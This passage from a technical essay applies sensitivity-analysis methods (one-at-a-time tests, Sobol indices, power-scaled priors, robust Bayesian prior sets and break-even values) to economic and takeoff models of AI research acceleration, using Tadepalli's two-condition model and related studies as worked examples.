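| 3 (default) | +32% | +9.7% | +2.1% |
| 6 | +37% | +18.3% | +3.7% |
| Unlimited | +43% | +30.1% | +5.6% |

All the figures compare 2030 with an economy without AI. GDP rises at every elasticity, but the effect on the average wage changes sign at an elasticity somewhere between 1 and 3, so only the conclusion that AI raises the average wage depends on this parameter.

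The paper also varies how slowly the wages of cognitive workers (managers, professionals, and sales and office staff) adjust. In the extreme scenario, going from fully flexible to very rigid wages lowers the GDP gain only from 37% to 29%, but raises unemployment among these workers from 2.6% to 24%. How much a parameter matters can therefore depend on the output, so the modeller has to repeat the test for each conclusion.

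Tests that vary one parameter at a time miss the effects of changing several together. In the substantial scenario, lowering the elasticity of capital supply to 1 turns a gain in total labour income of about 0.8% of GDP into a loss of about 1.4%. In a footnote, Korinek and colleagues combine that low elasticity with less favourable values for how many jobs AI takes over, how easily displaced workers find new jobs and how many new tasks appear. The loss grows to 4.3% of GDP, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84% of the gain in GDP. All these values are within the ranges the paper considers, but neither of its one-parameter tables shows an outcome like this.

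Testing every combination of values becomes impossible as the number of parameters grows. For a model with thirty parameters, such as *GATE*, trying a low and a high value of each parameter in turn takes 61 runs, including the default, while trying every combination of low, default and high values would take about 200 trillion.

### A model with two conditions and six inputs

Tadepalli's October 2026 model, the source of the 1.07 estimate for the returns to efficiency research, is small enough to illustrate the results of each kind of test. It splits AI progress into capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (the amount of research AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute).

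A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If AI becomes more efficient but can't take on new tasks, the tasks left to people hold research back. If AI takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same stock of compute has to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Each condition is a version of the threshold r > 1:

efficiency: r_E = g_ν / g_R > 1

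capability: r_C = k s g_h / ((1 − σ) g_R) > 1

Here g_ν, g_R and g_h are the growth rates of efficiency, research labour and the time horizon METR measures, in log points a year. The parameter s is the share of horizon growth that comes from better software instead of larger training runs. The parameter k describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks. At the baseline of k = 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The parameter σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks.

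Tadepalli gives each input a baseline value and a prior. The last column below shows how the smaller of the two returns, which determines the outcome, changes when one input varies across its range and the others stay at their baselines.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Prior | Smaller return, low to high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth, g_ν | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | log-normal | 0.49 to 2.35 |
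| Research labour growth, g_R | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | log-uniform | 1.44 to 0.80 |
| Time-horizon growth, g_h | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | log-normal | 1.07 throughout |
| Software share, s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | uniform | 1.07 throughout |
| Task-length parameter, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | log-uniform | 1.07 throughout |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | uniform | 1.07 throughout |

At the baseline, the efficiency returns are 1.07 and the capability returns are 3.45, so both conditions hold, though the first only barely. Judging by the last column, only the two growth rates in the efficiency condition matter, so the other four inputs could be left at their defaults.

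Testing one input at a time can miss combinations that change the conclusion. With k alone set to 0.52, the capability returns are still 1.4, and with σ alone set to 0.3 they are 1.9. With both changes they are 0.77, which is too low for an explosion. When Tadepalli varied all six inputs together, the capability condition failed in 15% of cases.

### Sobol indices

Tadepalli drew all six inputs independently from their priors 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of draws. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

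A Sobol index divides the variance of these outcomes among the inputs. Let Y be 1 if a draw meets both conditions and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of Y is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25. The index of input x is

S = 1 − E[Var(Y | x)] / Var(Y)

where Var(Y | x) is the variance that remains after someone learns x exactly, and E averages it over the possible values of x. Take efficiency growth. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest growth, 0% meet both conditions, and among the fastest fifth, 85% do. Someone who knew g_ν could therefore often predict the outcome. On average, 55% of the variance would remain, so the index is 0.45.

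| Input | Sobol index | Typical change in the share of draws after learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth, g_ν | 0.45 | 34 percentage points |
| Research labour growth, g_R | 0.11 | 17 |
| Task-length parameter, k | 0.02 | 7 |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.02 | 7 |
| Software share, s | 0.01 | 5 |
| Time-horizon growth, g_h | 0.00 | less than 4 |
| All except g_ν, together | 0.24 | 24 |

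The last column converts each index into a standard deviation, which is easier to interpret than a share of variance.

#### Where the other 31% goes

Learning g_ν removes 45% of the variance, and learning the other five inputs together removes 24%. The remaining 31% comes from the interaction between g_ν and the other five, so removing it requires learning all six.

Suppose, for example, that an explosion happens only if two fair coins both land heads. The probability of an explosion is then one quarter, and the variance of the outcome is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first coin an observer sees is tails, there will be no explosion and the variance falls to zero. If it is heads, the chance of an explosion is one half and the variance is 0.25. The two results are equally likely, so the average variance after seeing one coin is 0.125, a third less than before. Seeing either coin alone therefore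 removes a third of the variance on average, and the remaining third is removed only by seeing both.

In Tadepalli's model, if efficiency grows by 0.42 a year, the efficiency condition fails for every value of g_R in its range, so learning g_R doesn't help. If efficiency grows by 0.9, g_R may determine the outcome. Because the inputs interact, the 45% also understates how much g_ν matters. Learning the other five inputs but not g_ν would still leave 76% of the original variance, on average.

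#### Why σ has a small index

The prior on σ is very wide. Tadepalli writes that no estimate of this σ exists, since Whitfill and Wu measured how research labour substitutes for training and experiment compute, not inference compute. He therefore uses a uniform prior from 0, where no task can make up for another, to 0.83, the top of the range in *GATE*.

The prior on σ accounts for about half of the variance in the logarithm of the capability returns. But those returns are above one in 85% of draws, and in those draws a higher σ raises them further without changing whether an explosion occurs. Most of the remaining uncertainty about whether one occurs comes from the efficiency condition.

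σ still matters despite its small index. Repeating the simulation with σ fixed at 0 lowers the share of draws that meet both conditions to about 35%, and fixing it at 0.83 raises the share to about 56%. If research tasks can't substitute for each other at all, explosions are noticeably less likely in this model than the headline figure.

#### Indices depend on the priors

Sobol indices measure the share of the spread that each prior contributes, so changing one prior changes all the indices. The efficiency condition is the simplest example, because ln r_E = ln g_ν − ln g_R and the variances of the two terms add. With Tadepalli's priors, g_ν accounts for 85% of the variance in ln r_E and g_R accounts for 15%. If better measurements halved the spread of g_ν, the shares would become 58% and 42%, even with no new information about g_R.

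The index of σ can change in the same way. If researchers established that g_ν was 2.0, the efficiency condition would hold for every g_R in the range. The outcome would then depend only on capability, and the index of σ would rise from 0.02 to about 0.16.

Widening a prior can lower its index. If the uniform prior on σ ran up to 2.58, the higher of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, the index would fall to about 0.01, while the share of draws with an explosion would rise from 49% to 54%. The index would fall because the capability condition always holds above σ = 1, so most of the added values give the same result. With a uniform prior from 0 to 0.2, the share would be about 39%. A modeller who took an index of 0.02 to mean that any prior on σ would do could therefore change the share by 15 percentage points without noticing.

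Tadepalli cautions that the 49% is the share of draws from distributions he chose "to span the published evidence", not the probability of an explosion. He thinks the data are too noisy to support a precise probability. The same caution must apply to the indices, since they come from the same draws. Learning g_ν would remove 45% of a person's uncertainty only if their beliefs matched all six priors.

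The prior on g_ν pools four estimates of efficiency growth, with half the weight on one from the falling price of running AI models and a sixth on each of the others. In log points a year, the estimates are 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. Tadepalli averages them and averages their error ranges, which ignores how far apart they are. The lowest estimate ends up almost six standard deviations below the median of his prior on the log scale, so the simulation practically never draws a value that low. Drawing from each estimate separately, in proportion to its weight, would represent the disagreement more faithfully, but it only raises the share of draws that meet the efficiency condition from 56% to about 57%.

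The prior on s raises a different problem. Tadepalli draws the inputs independently because they come from unrelated data sources, but he derives s from an estimate of algorithmic progress, which is closely related to g_ν. If software has improved more slowly than he thinks, both inputs are probably too high. Drawing them independently understates how often both conditions fail together.

A sensitivity index can't measure the effect of an input that the model leaves out. Tadepalli's model omits compute for experiments, although he calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. This uncertainty about the equation adds nothing to the variance here, because the analysis varies only the inputs in the model.

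### Raising the prior to a power

Power-scaling tests the prior itself. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, raise the density of the prior to a power α and watch how the posterior moves:

new posterior ∝ p(θ)^α × likelihood

Raising the prior to a power α weakens it if α is below one and strengthens it if α is above one. For a normal prior, this keeps the mean and divides the standard deviation by √α. Scaling the likelihood in the same way is roughly equivalent to having fewer or more observations. The modeller can reweight the existing posterior draws by p(θ)^(α−1) instead of fitting the model again.

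Suppose a sceptic's prior on r is lognormal, with a median of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.3 in ln r. Combining this prior with the computer vision estimate of 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) gives a 42% probability that r exceeds one.

| P(r > 1) after changing the weight of | Half the weight | Original weight | Double the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior | 61% | 42% | 19% |
| The likelihood | 27% | 42% | 65% |

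The answer is sensitive to both the prior and the likelihood, and strengthening one has the opposite effect to strengthening the other. Kallioinen and colleagues read this pattern as a conflict between the prior and the data. If the data contained no information about r, the second row would be constant while the first still varied, which would indicate that the posterior mostly repeats the prior. If the answer is sensitive only to the likelihood, the data dominate and the modeller need not worry about the prior's strength.

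To automate the test, they measure the distance between the old and new posteriors and flag a parameter if that distance grows by at least 0.05 for each doubling of α. For a standard normal posterior, this threshold corresponds to the mean shifting by about 0.3 standard deviations.

In one of the paper's case studies, a regression predicts people's body fat from thirteen measurements such as height, weight and wrist size. Every coefficient had the same normal prior, with mean zero and standard deviation one, and the results looked reasonable. The test flagged only the wrist coefficient. Wrists vary much less between people than waists do, so the wrist coefficient has to be larger to have a similar effect, and a prior that was loose for the other measurements was tight for this one. After the priors were rescaled to the data, the estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86. The paper warns against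 adjusting a prior until the warning goes away, since a prior based on real knowledge may be correct even when it conflicts with the data.

#### What flat priors hide from the test

The test can't show whether a conclusion depends on a uniform prior, which is the case where takeoff modellers need it. A uniform density raised to any power is still uniform, so weakening or strengthening the prior this way leaves the conclusion unchanged.

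For a log-uniform prior, the test's result depends on whether the model's parameter is r or ln r, even though the beliefs and data are the same. For example, a log-uniform prior on r between 0.4 and 3.6 gives a 58% probability of acceleration. If the parameter is r, the prior density is proportional to 1/r. Doubling the power makes the density proportional to 1/r², which is the prior flat in 1/r, and the probability of acceleration falls to 33%. Halving the power raises the probability to 71%. If the parameter is ln r, the same prior has a constant density, so the probability stays at 58% whatever the power.

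Power-scaling also doesn't change the endpoints of a prior's range. A prior with an upper limit of 3.6 still has that limit after scaling, so the test can't show whether the modeller set it too low.

The worst case is a uniform prior combined with data that contain no information about the parameter, since scaling either the prior or the likelihood then leaves the posterior unchanged. Kallioinen and colleagues expect such cases to show up as problems in fitting the model, and don't pursue them. That expectation is reasonable for an unbounded flat prior, which often has no valid posterior, but a model with a uniform prior on σ between 0 and 0.83 will run without errors. A modeller who looks only at prior sensitivity will see a zero and may be reassured, when the zero for likelihood sensitivity would have shown that the data don't inform the parameter.

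### Reporting a range over a set of priors

Scaling one prior tests only a narrow family of alternatives. A broader method uses a set of priors and reports every answer they produce.

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, developed this for models with unidentified parameters. On a balanced growth path, for example, the data update the prior on r but not the prior on λ and β given r. Their method would use a single prior on r and every possible prior on λ and β given r.

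For each value of r in the posterior, the modeller finds the lowest and highest results that any permitted values of λ and β could give. The modeller then averages the lowest results and the highest results separately.

Suppose λ and β both lie between 0 and 1, and the data leave r equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. A tenfold increase in research effort would initially speed up progress by a factor of 10^λ. Since β can't exceed 1, λ can't exceed r, so the speed-up is between 1 and 2.5 if r is 0.4, and between 1 and 6.3 if r is 0.8. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends shows that every prior consistent with these limits gives an expected speed-up between 1 and 4.4.

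More data would pin down only r. Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that the range of posterior means converges to the set of values consistent with the data, or to the interval that spans the set if it has gaps. The range doesn't shrink to a point, as a single prior's posterior sometimes does without justification. *SVARs with breaks* and similar work in macroeconomics use the approach to separate the data's contribution from the prior's.

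*SVARs with breaks* (2024) applies it to models of how economic shocks spread when the economy's behaviour changes partway through the record.

The range still depends on the limits the modeller sets. If β can go up to 2, the top of the range in the example rises from 4.4 to about 8.2. If the data contain no information about r with hardware held constant, the method allows any probability of acceleration from 0% to 100%, which accurately reflects the lack of evidence but doesn't help a decision-maker.

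Modellers can choose a smaller set of priors. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, review several ways to construct one. A common choice is to give a base prior 90% of the weight and let any prior take the other 10%. If the base prior gives acceleration a probability of 58%, the probability ranges from 52% to 62% across the set. The 90% is another judgement, but critics can see and dispute it. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) generalises Giacomini and Kitagawa's method so that the set can exclude some priors on the unidentified part.

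When different priors give a range of results, a decision-maker can choose the option with the least bad worst case. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) does this for economic policy by picking the policy whose highest expected loss across the set of priors is lowest. This removes the dependence on a prior that the data can't revise, but gives a lot of influence to the most pessimistic prior in the set.

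In Tadepalli's model, the method works well for σ. If the other five priors stay as they are, any prior on σ between 0 and 0.83, whatever its shape, puts the share of explosions between about 35% and 56%. Allowing values above 0.83 doesn't raise the upper figure, because the capability condition already holds in practically every draw at 0.83. For efficiency growth, the corresponding range is 0% to about 85%. These ranges are more useful than the indices to someone who distrusts the priors, since they don't depend on how Tadepalli distributed probability within each input's range.

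### Break-even values

Break-even analysis avoids setting a prior on one parameter. The modeller solves for the value at which the conclusion changes, then asks whether the true value is likely to be above or below it.

Rearranging Tadepalli's capability condition gives

σ > 1 − k s g_h / g_R

At the baseline, the right-hand side is 1 − 1.35 = −0.35. σ can't be negative, so the condition holds for every σ from 0 up to 1, and it holds automatically above 1. Anyone who accepts the other baseline values doesn't need a prior on σ to decide whether capability is improving fast enough.

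But a break-even value depends on the other values used to calculate it. Tadepalli's baseline for k comes from the 15 tasks in METR's suite that took people more than four hours. Including all tasks that took more than one hour lowers k to 0.52, and σ then has to exceed 0.46. The condition would still hold at the σ values that some published models assume, 0.5 and 0.67, but by a much smaller margin.

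For efficiency, the break-even growth rate equals the growth rate of research labour, which is 0.86 log points a year, or 2.4-fold. The four estimates behind Tadepalli's prior correspond to growth of 3.2-fold, 2.7-fold, 2.5-fold and 1.1-fold, so three are above the break-even rate and one is far below it. If research effort includes compute for experiments, the break-even rate rises to almost 3.2-fold, and only the highest estimate exceeds it, barely. This comparison summarises the evidence at least as well as the 49% does.

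#### How much one unit of capability has to be worth

Cunningham and colleagues use the same approach for the parameter they know least about, the response of research effort to better AI. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, as before, is

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

They set r to 1. For the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. A regression of ECI scores on the natural logarithm of training compute has a slope of about 6.5, so tripling the compute adds about 7 points. They assume better algorithms raise the score the same way more compute does.

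The break-even value for the remaining term is 1/6.5, or about 0.15. To reach it, one more ECI point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. By the paper's figures, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least that much.

One comparison uses the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Studies at the start of that period found no clear benefit from AI on engineering work, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Spreading that gain evenly over the 16 points gives 9% a point, below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because the staff's estimate is likely too high and a gain in people's own work raises total research output by less.

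The conclusion nevertheless depends on r. At r = 0.83, the estimate for chess, the threshold rises to about 19% a point. At r = 2.1, which corresponds to the fastest published estimate of software progress, it falls to about 7%, so 9% is enough. The conclusion changes at an r of about 1.8. Solving for one unknown therefore still requires a prior on r.

The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became far more useful to researchers. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those points was worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to be rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation is decent evidence that the loop was too weak over the whole period, but much weaker evidence that it is too weak today.

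The missing number can also be estimated from spending instead of surveys. If companies buy research inputs cost-effectively, the response of research effort to capability equals γ times the share of research spending that goes to inference compute. γ measures how well better AI researchers substitute for more of them, and in older estimates it ranges from 0.15 to 0.3. With r still at 1 and γ at 0.3, the condition holds only if inference takes up at least 51% of research spending. At γ = 0.15, no share is high enough. AI companies know this share and could publish it, so it is a more practical target for measurement than the productivity gain from one ECI point.

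A break-even value doesn't include the probability that the true value lies beyond it. This doesn't matter if all the plausible values are on one side, as with σ at Tadepalli's baseline. If they are on both sides, as with r and efficiency growth, a decision-maker still has to judge how likely each side is. An expert can estimate that single probability directly, without specifying a whole distribution.
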